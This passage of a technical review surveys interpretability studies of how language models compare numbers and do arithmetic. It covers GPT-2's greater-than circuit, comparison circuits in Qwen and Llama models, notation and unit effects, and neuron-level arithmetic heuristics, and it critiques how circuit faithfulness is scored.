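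GPT-2 can count down, though. Given eight numbers that fall by one each time, it put more than 90% of its probability on the right next number for most prompts. It used a different circuit for this task. Removing head 4.10 from that circuit destroyed its performance, while head 9.1, the year circuit's most direct link to the output, was not important. GPT-2 therefore has some mechanism for finding the previous number, which complicates the capacity explanation, but it appears to lack a way to favour the whole range of smaller numbers.

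### What the year circuit shares with counting

Lan and Barez mainly studied rising sequences, to see whether GPT-2 small uses the same components to continue digits, number words and months. Each prompt gave four consecutive members, such as "1 2 3 4", and they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct next member to an incorrect one. The digits went up to 100, but the number words only went up to twenty because the model couldn't continue them further.

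To find each circuit, the researchers removed attention heads one at a time and made a removal permanent if performance stayed above a threshold. They swept backwards and forwards through the layers until they could remove nothing more. Then they ran each circuit on the other two kinds of sequence:

| Circuit | On digits | On number words | On months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97% | 99% | 82% |
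| Number words | 53% | 97% | 71% |
| Months | 17% | 71% | 97% |

The digits circuit handles all three sequences well, but the months circuit nearly fails on digits. Part of the digits circuit's success probably comes from its size. When Lan and Barez pruned the circuits further, so that each kept about 80% of performance on its own task, the digits circuit reached only 56% on number words and 70% on months. The heads and connections common to all three circuits did not reach 60% on any task by themselves.

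Three heads were important in every case. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. In prompts that mixed months in order with digits out of order, it connected the months to each other but not the digits. Head 7.11 appears to pass information about the sequence to the last position, and it is one of the two heads that joined the year circuit on the rising list of years. Head 9.1 attends to the most recent number and promotes the next one.

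Lan and Barez tested this last role by checking which tokens each head's output ranked in the top five. Head 9.1 promoted the next member for 87% of tokens and the original token for 59%. Heads 7.10 and 8.11, which also belong to the year circuit, mostly copied. Head 7.10 promoted the original token for 87% of tokens and the next member for 49%, while head 8.11 did so for 76% and 26%.

In the earlier picture, the heads copy the start year and the MLPs find the later ones. For the input "78", however, the top three tokens in head 9.1's output were 79, 80 and 81, so at least one head in the year circuit also ranks larger numbers higher before MLPs 9 to 11 act. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a similar bias in Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, whose head for producing the next item in a sequence scores numbers above the input higher than numbers below it. Some of GPT-2's greater-than behaviour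 may therefore be a by-product of learning to count.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2024), a later version of the sequence study, also examines the MLPs. The researchers placed numbers inside repeated sentences about people "born in 2", "born in 3" and so on, and applied the logit lens after each layer. In 1,531 of 1,536 samples, the most recent number was the top prediction by MLP 8, and the next number was the top prediction from MLP 9 onwards. The same switch occurred in 97% of samples with months and 91% with number words. MLP 9 also does much of the comparing in the year circuit.

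Their experiments on the larger Llama-2-7B suggest that components used for sequences are also used for other tasks. Removing the components used for month sequences made the model fail on 92% of 50 single-digit additions, while removing randomly chosen components made it fail on about 16%.

Still, Lan, Torr and Barez judge that the year circuit differs from the counting circuits more than it overlaps with them. It doesn't include head 4.4, which had the largest effect on the digits and months tasks in the first study. Lan and Barez also tested the year circuit with their own ablation method and score. The heads that Hanna and colleagues had identified reached 85% of the full model's performance. A new search found another circuit that reached 97% and shared many of those heads.

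### Has GPT-2 memorized the answer?

One explanation for this mixture of successes and errors is that GPT-2 retrieves stored answers from a lookup table in several contexts, including some where those answers are wrong. Hanna and colleagues write on their poster that the circuit "may have memorized the greater-than response".

The price prompt is evidence against the narrowest version of this idea, that GPT-2 uses a table only for the length of events. Beyond that, the transfer tests can't distinguish a table from a comparison procedure, because they keep the same two-digit start numbers and answers. The wrong answers can't either, because even a perfect comparison procedure would fail on years BC if the model always used it to find the larger number.

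The neurons are more helpful evidence, and they make a table with a separate entry for each start year unlikely. Such a table would need neurons that respond to single years, but the most important neurons in MLP 10 respond to much wider ranges. GPT-2 could still store a compressed table of overlapping ranges, but that would be hard to tell apart from a collection of rules. A decisive test would need start numbers that GPT-2 had little chance to memorize, and two-digit numbers are too common for that.

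Hanna and colleagues conclude that the circuit lies somewhere between memorization and generalization. They give three reasons on their poster: the circuit performs greater-than in several contexts, it has not learned general mathematical knowledge, and it may have memorized its response.

The verdict covers both how widely the circuit operates and how it arrives at a larger number, and these questions can have different answers. "In between" fairly describes how widely it operates. It gave right answers on three of the new prompts and wrong ones on two, and GPT-2 didn't use it on the other three. For the second question, the poster offers only the possibility of memorization, which nobody has tested directly. The lack of wider mathematical knowledge doesn't help answer that question, because a calculator with only an addition key still adds by a general method.

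### What the prompts left unchanged

Hanna and colleagues describe these analyses as primarily qualitative. They say a full answer would require a definition of circuit similarity, which they leave to others. They also say that testing so few tasks can't prove the circuit generalizes to every greater-than operation in GPT-2.

Their choice of prompts also left out several basic changes:

- **Twentieth-century years.** GPT-2 usually reads a year such as 1932 as one token, so there is no separate "32" for the heads to copy. These years are among the most common in modern text, and the model must handle them in some other way.
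- **Numbers of other lengths.** The missing part of the answer always has two digits. The BC prompt shortens the year to three digits but still asks for the last two.
- **A change of century.** A war that began in 1795 could easily end in 1802, but a prompt that finishes with "17" rules this out.
- **Ordinary text.** All the prompts are short, artificial sentences or bare lists, with no other numbers or dates nearby to confuse the model.

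Later work has filled few of these gaps. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model, using a million random pairs of normal and counterfactual prompts for each circuit. All three did much worse on their worst inputs than on average. The gap was smallest for the greater-than circuit, while the other two had worst cases more than five standard deviations from their averages. This is mildly reassuring about the greater-than circuit's reliability on its own task, but it gives little evidence about new wordings.

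Two studies from 2026 involve different wordings, and their results seem at first to disagree. The circuits that Wu and colleagues extracted from individual prompts differed between templates. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that year and price prompts in GPT-2 small belong to one family, handled mainly by heads 9.1 and 10.7.

The difference may come largely from the method. Zhang and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each prompt, all with the same ending, and computed how strongly the model's score depended on each weight. They averaged the results over the paraphrases before looking for important components. Averaging emphasizes what the paraphrases share and hides what is particular to one, so it can't show whether each wording uses the same heads.

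The shared part also has a modest effect. Restoring the signal from heads 9.1 and 10.7 raised the score by 0.32 on year prompts and 0.40 on price prompts. Restoring the signal from nine early heads that help with all 12 tasks in the study raised it by 0.99 and 0.86. Head 10.7 isn't part of the original year circuit.

Neither study tested the original seven heads and four MLPs on a series of paraphrases. No published work appears to have done so, or to have measured the circuit's faithfulness on naturally occurring text.

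## How do larger models compare numbers when the question is worded differently?

GPT-2 small tends to predict larger numbers after many kinds of text, but it fails when a sentence states the comparison, as in "1732 is smaller than 17". Larger models handle stated comparisons easily. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost every model sorted numbers and found the smallest or largest with perfect accuracy. With these models, researchers can put both numbers in the prompt and trace how the model compares them.

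### A yes-or-no question

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They chose this wording over the year-span prompt because they wanted a circuit that judges whether a comparison is true, and they thought models might complete the year-span prompt by continuing a familiar pattern instead. All six models ranked the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", above the wrong one on at least 98% of 1,000 random prompts.

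To make a counterfactual prompt, the researchers swapped the two numbers. "Is 1987 > 1923?" and "Is 1923 > 1987?" contain the same tokens but have opposite answers. They then patched one component at a time from the original prompt into the swapped one and scored the effect on the answer's logit:

score = (patched − swapped) / (original − swapped)

A score of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the original result.

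In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, heads 24.5 and 24.7 had the highest scores at the last position of the prompt, at 0.37 and 0.20. No other head exceeded 0.08. Path patching showed that head 20.12 was the strongest input to both, with scores of 0.15 and 0.10. Head 24.5 was the main contributor to a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 was the main contributor to a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No".

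Bhardia and colleagues then plotted the heads' outputs on the two directions along which they vary most. The "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups. The running state showed this separation entering layer 25 but not entering layer 24. They conclude that these heads create the greater-than signal rather than merely amplify an existing one. Adding or subtracting the main direction of a head's output also shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion, and often reversed its answer.

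The plots are weaker evidence than the steering. They would not show a comparison result stored along a less variable direction. The result could also already exist at another position, since attention heads move information between positions. Head 24.5 might only copy the result from the second number's position to the end of the prompt.

It is also unclear whether the signal means "the first number is larger" or "the answer is Yes". The study used only the greater-than sign, so the two were always true together. Asking "Is 1923 < 1987?" would separate them, because the answer is "Yes" but the first number is smaller.

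### Longer numbers and other models

For Qwen2.5-3B, Bhardia and colleagues repeated the patching with two-digit and eight-digit numbers. The same two heads, 24.5 and 24.7, ranked first and second each time, scoring 0.27 and 0.14 with two digits and 0.47 and 0.29 with eight. At every length, patching the first digit of each number measurably changed the answer.

The results suggest a mechanism that works for numbers of any length, but random numbers test this only weakly. If the digits are drawn evenly, two numbers of equal length have different first digits in eight cases out of nine, so the first digit alone settles the comparison. A model that used only the first digit would therefore show much the same pattern at two, four and eight digits. The researchers' example, 1923 and 1987, is harder because the first two digits match and the model has to compare the third. Such pairs are rare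 among random numbers, so they have little effect on the average.

For the other models, they used four-digit numbers only. The table lists the two highest-scoring heads in each model.

| Model | Accuracy | Top head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) |
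| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.1% | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 99.8% | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) |

Bhardia and colleagues argue that the four Qwen models share one kind of circuit and that Llama and Gemma work differently. In Llama, the "Yes" and "No" prompts are already separate in the state entering layer 13, before the top head in layer 15. In Gemma, partial separation begins around layer 18, seven layers before its top head. The researchers think the comparison in these two models is spread over many components.

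Gemma's scores fit this account well, since no head stands out. Llama's fit it less well, because its top head scores more than twice as high as its second, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B. Among the Qwen models, the strongest connection into a top head scored 0.25 in Qwen3-1.7B, but no connection scored above 0.02 in Qwen3-4B or above 0.07 in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for a shared circuit is therefore strongest for the two smallest models.

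### Choosing the larger of two numbers

In a second study, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined the comparison itself in much more detail, with a different wording. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 70 and 55 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

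The counterfactual prompts changed only one of the two numbers. For example, the model normally answers 55 when the numbers are 33 and 55. When the researchers inserted a signal taken from the first number in a prompt with 70 and 55, the model answered 33 instead. If the signal had carried the answer itself, the model would have answered 70. The signal carried information about size, so the model treated the first number as the larger one and then read its digits from the original prompt.

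Hindupur and colleagues describe the comparison in four steps.

**The model places each number on a scale.** The running states for different numbers lie along a curve, as in the helical representations other researchers have found, but a single direction through those states is enough to control the comparison. A number's coordinate along this direction rises roughly with its logarithm. The researchers found the direction for the first number using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping the states' coordinates along it changes the answer in the intended way.

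**An attention head brings the numbers together.** From the position of the second number, head 14.14 attends to the first number, whatever its value. It copies the first number's size and writes it along a new direction, almost at right angles to the second number's. The running state at the second number then contains the sum

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, f₁ and f₂ convert them to positions on their scales, and v₁ and v₂ are the two directions. Each pair of numbers is now a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest.

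**Neurons in layer 14 compare numbers within limited regions of the plane.** Each neuron in Qwen multiplies two readings of the running state. One reading acts as a gate, so a neuron can be active in one region and nearly silent elsewhere. Neuron 9459 distinguishes a larger second number from a smaller one, but only within a certain range. Neuron 6150 only marks a region and doesn't compare the numbers.

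**Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results.** For almost every pair of two-digit numbers, they respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively otherwise. Several of them write to the same direction in the running state, which then holds the answer as one of two values.

Qwen uses local comparisons, even though a single neuron receives both numbers and could in principle compare them by subtracting one from the other. In GPT-2's year circuit, no single neuron could compare the years, because each received only the start year.

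### How strong the evidence for each step is

Hindupur and colleagues tested the steps on 400 new examples. The table shows how often each replacement made the model choose the intended number, judged by the first digit of its answer.

| What they replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| First number's direction, at its own position | 94% | Not tested |
| First number's direction, in the output of head 14.14 | 46% | 0% |
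| Second number's direction | 0% | 79% |
| The plane containing both | 81% | 95% |
| The whole state after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |
| The answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

Replacing the plane works nearly as well as replacing the whole state, although the plane has two dimensions and the state has 3,584. This is good evidence that the plane holds most of what the model needs for the comparison.

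Replacing the whole layer-13 state at the first number's position succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 94% for replacing a single direction within it. The whole state also carries the old number's digits, which may interfere. But the gap is also a reason for caution, because distributed alignment search can find directions that influence the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Two findings ease this concern. A second training run found almost the same direction, and head 14.14 and the neurons provide evidence that doesn't depend on a trained direction.

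The researchers estimated the effect of each of the 37,888 neurons in MLPs 14 and 15, once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both times. Freezing these twelve at their old values significantly weakened the effect of replacing the plane. The researchers don't claim that the model needs any of these parts, because it may have other ways to reach the same answer.

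### Three numbers and three digits

With three numbers, the same model keeps track of the largest so far. Given 40, 90 and 70, it compares 90 with 40 as before and stores a "yes" at the second number. At the third, heads 14.14 and 14.18 bring in the sizes of the first two numbers, and neurons make local comparisons in a space that is now three-dimensional. The model then stores a "no", which doesn't indicate which earlier number was larger.

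At the last token, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number, and the state there contains the answer's position. Hindupur and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the model checks the stored results from last to first and stops at the first yes, which would be 90 here. Their evidence for the three-number case is also weaker, because most replacements shifted the logits without changing the answer often enough to measure.

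This extends the original task, but the wording is almost the same. The study has no prompts about the minimum, no yes-or-no questions and no sentences in which the comparison is implied. The researchers tried three-digit numbers only to check whether a single direction still controls the first number's size. It did in 86% of cases in one training run and 80% in a second, but the directions found in the two runs were less similar than those for two-digit numbers. The researchers didn't trace the copying head or the twelve neurons for longer numbers.

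They also chose numbers with different first digits and a gap of more than 10, so that they could recognize the answer from its first token. The model compares 47 and 48 correctly, but the swap experiments don't show how it does this.

### Two accounts of one model

Both studies cover Qwen2.5-7B, yet the components they identify hardly overlap.

| | Bhardia and colleagues | Hindupur and colleagues |
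|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" | "The maximum of 70 and 55 is" |
| Answer | "Yes" or "No" | One of the two numbers |
| Model variant | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| What changes between paired prompts | The order of the numbers | One number |
| Where they patched heads | At the last token | Mainly at the second number |
| Main components | Heads 18.15, 20.1 and 18.4 | Head 14.14 and twelve neurons in MLPs 14 and 15 |

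(The main text of Bhardia and colleagues gives the top head as 18.5, but their tables and plots have 18.15.)

The choice of method could explain much of the difference. Bhardia and colleagues searched for heads only at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the second number. If the model compares the numbers as soon as it has read both, as Hindupur and colleagues found, the search would miss the comparison and find the heads that later carry its result forward. The order of the layers fits this explanation, since the comparison takes place in layers 14 and 15 and the heads at the last token are in layers 18 and 20. In the three-number task, the answer also reaches the last token in layer 20, though through a different head, 20.27.

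On this interpretation, the two studies describe different stages of one process. Patching head 14.14 at the second number in a yes-or-no prompt would test this interpretation, but neither study did that.

The method of patching heads also matters. Hindupur and colleagues found that inserting one head's output into an otherwise unchanged run had almost no effect, so they restored part of the earlier state along with it. Bhardia and colleagues inserted one head at a time, so they could have missed heads that work only in combination with others.

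The wording of the question probably explains part of the remaining difference. A model asked for the larger number has to find that number again and copy its digits, while a model asked a yes-or-no question has to turn the result of the comparison into a word. The final steps must therefore differ even if the comparison is the same.

Small changes of wording seem less likely to be responsible. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the circuits for an original and a reworded instruction in Qwen2.5-7B shared 75% of their connections on one task, compared with under 5% expected by chance. Also renaming the labels in the prompt made more difference, with an overlap of 43% to 50% on that task in another model, Gemma-3-12B. Neither change was as large as switching from naming a number to answering yes or no.

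The model variant is the hardest factor to judge. The instruct version was trained further to follow instructions, which might have moved or strengthened some components. Neither study compared the two versions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Numbers in different notations

Wording can also affect how a model treats the numbers themselves. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models how similar two numbers are, for all pairs from 0 to 999. The answers reflected both the numbers' values and their digits as text, so the models treated 100 and 200 as close because they differ in one character. On average, differences in the text alone explained 21% of the variation in the answers. This fell to 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and rose to 31% when it marked them as strings. Both value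 and text affected the answers in every context tested.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answers whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger in one prompt format but not in another. Three of the four other number pairs tested did not show this effect.

Changing the notation causes much more trouble. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" One number in each pair was in scientific notation and the other in ordinary form, and the numbers had two to nine digits. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50% and 70% of 1,600 test questions correctly; guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, reached 94%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

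For each open model, the researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts which number is larger from the model's internal state at the end of the question. The probes were right 94% to 99% of the time. Most of these models therefore contained information about the right answer that they didn't use when answering.

The comparison between the two scores is slightly unfair to the models, because each probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, whereas the model was given only one worked example. Llama-2-7B seems to have followed the position of the answer in that example instead of comparing the numbers. It always chose the second number when the example's answer came second, and always the first when the researchers reversed the example.

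Modest training on the same 8,000 questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective, which strengthened the internal comparison, raised the average to 95% and helped six of the seven models.

Yuchi and colleagues note that a probe can show that information is present, but not how the model uses it. Their results still suggest where the failure might begin. They could most easily read the size of a number in scientific notation from the last layers, which they think is too late for the model to use it in a comparison. That would fit the account of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the comparison happens about halfway through the network. But this explanation combines findings from different models, and nobody has traced the comparison circuit on numbers in scientific notation.

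The two notations also may not share one scale. A probe trained on both predicted the size of numbers in either notation almost perfectly. But a probe trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variation in the size of numbers in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary decimals.

### Quantities with units

Units add a further step, because the larger number may belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? The answer is". They varied the units of length and mass, the wording and the way of writing each unit. To measure how close two quantities are, they used:

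margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the logarithms is about +1.96 for the numbers and −2 for the units. The margin is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger.

All the models did well when the margin was large in either direction and much worse when it was near zero. Changing the wording or the unit names affected overall accuracy but not this pattern.

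The researchers then looked for simple rules that predict how strongly a model prefers one quantity to the other. For Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths, the exact margin between the two quantities explained 69% of the variation. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the margin explained only 2%, while the crude cues explained 76%. If the model had converted both quantities to one unit and compared them accurately, the margin should have explained far more of the variation in these close cases.

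They also used distributed alignment search to replace two parts of the model's internal state at once, taking the number difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another. In the middle layers, the answer changed as predicted around 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the total size of each quantity worked less well. The replacements worked best at the end of the second unit, which is consistent with Hindupur and colleagues' view that the comparison begins as soon as both items are available. This held for two wordings of the question.

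The replacement experiment suggests that the model represents the number difference and the unit difference separately, but this doesn't by itself favour heuristics. The two differences add up to the exact margin, so a model that calculated both precisely and added them would never make a mistake. The evidence for heuristics comes mainly from the close comparisons, where the exact values of the two differences explained only 6% of the variation and their signs alone explained 76%.

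These results apply to answers the models give immediately, without writing out their reasoning. In sample outputs, a version of Qwen3-4B that does write out its reasoning often converted the units, for instance turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

### Do local comparisons add up to an algorithm?

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a rule based on simple cues that gives the wrong answer for at least one valid pair. By that definition, the layer-14 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are heuristics, because each is useful only in part of the range. But the model as a whole is right for every pair of two-digit numbers, so the combined procedure doesn't meet the definition on that range.

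Hindupur and colleagues call the whole procedure an algorithm, in which the model puts both numbers on a scale, brings them together and compares them. This is reasonable for the early steps, which are the same for every pair. The comparison step looks more like a bag of heuristics, with different neurons responsible for different ranges. But this division doesn't rule out an algorithm, since comparing numbers digit by digit also consists of small comparisons.

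The digit-by-digit method handles longer numbers by repeating the same step, whereas a set of neurons fitted to two-digit ranges might not help with a number like 3,000. The single direction that represents a number's size does extend to three digits, but it represents only the input to the comparison.

A model that relied only on the roughly logarithmic scale would struggle to compare large numbers that are close together. On such a scale, the distance between 9,871 and 9,872 is about 860 times smaller than the distance between 11 and 12. A digit-by-digit method would avoid this problem.

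Existing accuracy figures are a weak test of this. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 99.7% of random four-digit questions, but only about 0.2% of random four-digit pairs differ by less than 10. Yuchi and colleagues' models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, which suggests they may also use the digits directly. A better test would use long numbers that differ only in their last digits, and freeze the twelve comparison neurons while the model answers. If accuracy fell as it does for two-digit numbers, the same neurons would be comparing numbers well outside the range in which the researchers found them.

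## How do individual neurons produce the answer to an arithmetic problem?

Adding two integers between 0 and 300 has 601 possible answers, whereas comparing two numbers has only two. A model that answers in one step has to score the right number above all the others. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) looked for where in the network this happens.

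### Where the result first appears

Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used six wordings for each operation, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and "25 + 7 =", and put two solved examples before each question. They then replaced one layer's attention or MLP output at a time with its value from a prompt with different numbers, and measured how far this moved the model towards the other prompt's answer.

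The first MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects.

To distinguish components that carry the two numbers from those that hold only the result, the researchers ran a control experiment on pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component between the paired problems should still disturb the model if the component carries the numbers, but should change little if it holds only the result. In the original experiment, the last-position MLPs in the second half of the network had accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale. With equal answers, their share fell to 4.4%, while the attention layers that mattered stayed much the same. Three other models showed a similar drop in the MLPs' share. Stolfo and colleagues conclude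 that attention carries the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where late MLPs produce the result.

The late MLPs mattered much less for other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from a sentence, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Their share also rose from 13.5% to 24.7% in Pythia-2.8B when fine-tuning raised its accuracy on problems with three numbers from under 1% to about 40%.

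These experiments mostly treated each MLP as a single unit. They locate the result but don't explain how thousands of neurons arrive at it.

### From layers to neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues proposed the bag of heuristics in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They analysed Llama-3-8B in detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

Each of their prompts has four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =". Both numbers lie between 0 and 300, and the answer must be a single token, which rules out negative results and, in Llama 3, anything above 1,000. The prompts contain no solved examples, so the circuit shouldn't include parts used only to process examples. The researchers kept only problems that the model answers correctly.

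They paired each prompt with a counterfactual one, such as "21 + 17 =", and patched one component at a time. Their score follows the one that Stolfo and colleagues used:

E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer (158), r′ is the counterfactual answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose patching lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. Each fraction then equals 1, and so does E. Because E measures relative changes, a tiny rise in the probability of an unlikely answer can count as much as a large fall in that of the likely one. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, because the same components scored highest when the researchers used logits instead.

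In Llama-3-8B, the first MLP adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy information to the last position, with head 16.21 copying from the first number, head 2.2 from the operator and head 15.13 from the second number. When the researchers stopped earlier tokens from passing information to the positions these heads read, the circuit worked as well as before. Each head therefore delivers information about only one token, and the calculation must happen at the last position.

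Linear probes gave the same location, since they could read the right answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. The researchers then patched individual neurons in these later MLPs and found that few had much effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and set the others to their average values. This gave 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers analysed each operation separately because many important neurons matter for only one.

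### Why a faithfulness of 0.96 can hide wrong answers

Before narrowing the circuit to single neurons, Nikankin and colleagues measured its average faithfulness at 0.96. They conclude that it accounts for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic prompts. But the score they use for performance is a ratio:

NL = logit of the right answer / largest logit of any token

Suppose the correct answer is 158, and the circuit alone gives 158 a logit of 24 and 168 a logit of 25. The ratio is 24/25 = 0.96, but the circuit answers 168, which is about 2.7 times as probable as 158. The full faithfulness formula also subtracts a baseline. If the fully ablated model had a ratio of 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness would be (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92, which is still high for a circuit that gives the wrong answer.

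The ratio also changes if a constant is added to every logit, even though the model's probabilities stay the same. Adding 75, for example, turns 24/25 into 99/100. Nikankin and colleagues call the ratio a proxy for accuracy, and it probably does rise as a circuit improves, but the figure of 0.96 doesn't show how many problems the circuit would get right by itself.

Among later studies, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses the same ratio, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) subtracts the counterfactual answer's logit from the right answer's. The subtraction is better, but it would miss the mistake above. If the counterfactual answer were 38, the right answer, 158, could score far above it while 168 scored higher than both.

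Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compare the right answer with its strongest rival:

margin = logit of the right answer − largest logit of any other candidate

In the example, the margin is 24 − 25 = −1, and a negative margin always means an error. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) adds a general reason to check answers as well as scores. When two answers are nearly tied, a small change can flip the choice, while a larger change away from a tie may not affect it.

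Researchers also can't assume that a circuit explains a model's mistakes if they found and tested it only on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a published circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, again in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness was 0.956, and it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. On prompts the model got wrong, the circuit gave the same wrong answer only 15.2% of the time. An arithmetic circuit might reproduce more of the mistakes, since this test used a different task and model.

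### Rules that a neuron can match

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many plots showed clear shapes, such as stripes or bands. They then applied the logit lens to the vector each neuron adds to the running state, to see which numbers it makes more likely as the output.

A *direct heuristic* responds to the two numbers in the problem together and promotes matching answers. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. An *indirect heuristic* responds to one number in the problem and often adds information for later layers to use, so the numbers it seems to promote may be unrelated to the answer.

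From these plots, the researchers defined five types of rule:

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in some interval | Neuron 9208 in layer 31 fires for sums from 240 to 270 and most favours 250 to 259 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Neuron 1463 in layer 17 fires when a number being added leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 |
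| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Neuron 2919 in layer 31 fires for sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Neuron 8806 in layer 30 fires for subtractions such as 40 − 40 and favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The result of a division is one of two to four unrelated numbers | A neuron that favours 4, 5 and 7 |

An automatic procedure then checked every important neuron against every rule. Suppose 1,000 problems satisfy a rule. The procedure takes the 1,000 problems on which the neuron is most active and counts how many satisfy the rule. If at least 600 do, the overlap reaches the threshold of 0.6 and the neuron receives that label. For direct heuristics, the procedure first multiplies the neuron's activation by how much its vector promotes the right answer, so a neuron that fires on the right problems but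 promotes the wrong numbers doesn't receive the label. One neuron can receive several labels.

The procedure labelled 91% of the top neurons for each operation. The rest had no pattern that the researchers could identify.

This percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would still overlap with an "even number" rule by about 0.5, not far below the threshold of 0.6. Some rules are even broader. Taken literally, the published definitions include a rule for divisions with a result between 0 and 10, which about 96% of the valid division problems satisfy, so every neuron would pass. Applying the procedure to unimportant neurons as well would show how much the labels distinguish, but the study doesn't report that comparison. Matches with narrow rules are much more convincing, because a neuron is very unlikely to reach the threshold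 for one by accident.

The researchers also had no set of correct labels to test the threshold against, so they chose 0.6 by estimating the false matches and missed matches by hand. Even when a neuron matches its label well, the label can be imprecise. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 is labelled "result divisible by 8", but the ten numbers its vector favours most are all divisible by 16.

Naganna and colleagues applied the same procedure and threshold to neurons in Llama-3-8B that were important for all three formats: equations, code and word problems. Nearly all of these neurons received a label in every format, at least for addition, subtraction and multiplication. But on average only 30.6% belonged to exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. Some neurons may really respond differently to different formats, or the labels may change when a neuron's activations shift slightly across the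 threshold.

### How partial rules can single out 158

No rule in the table determines the answer to 226 − 68, but a few together can. The rule for results between 150 and 180 comes from the neuron in layer 24. The other two rules below are an illustration. They belong to types that Nikankin and colleagues found, but the researchers didn't identify them as the ones Llama uses for this problem. Suppose each matching rule adds one unit to a number's logit:

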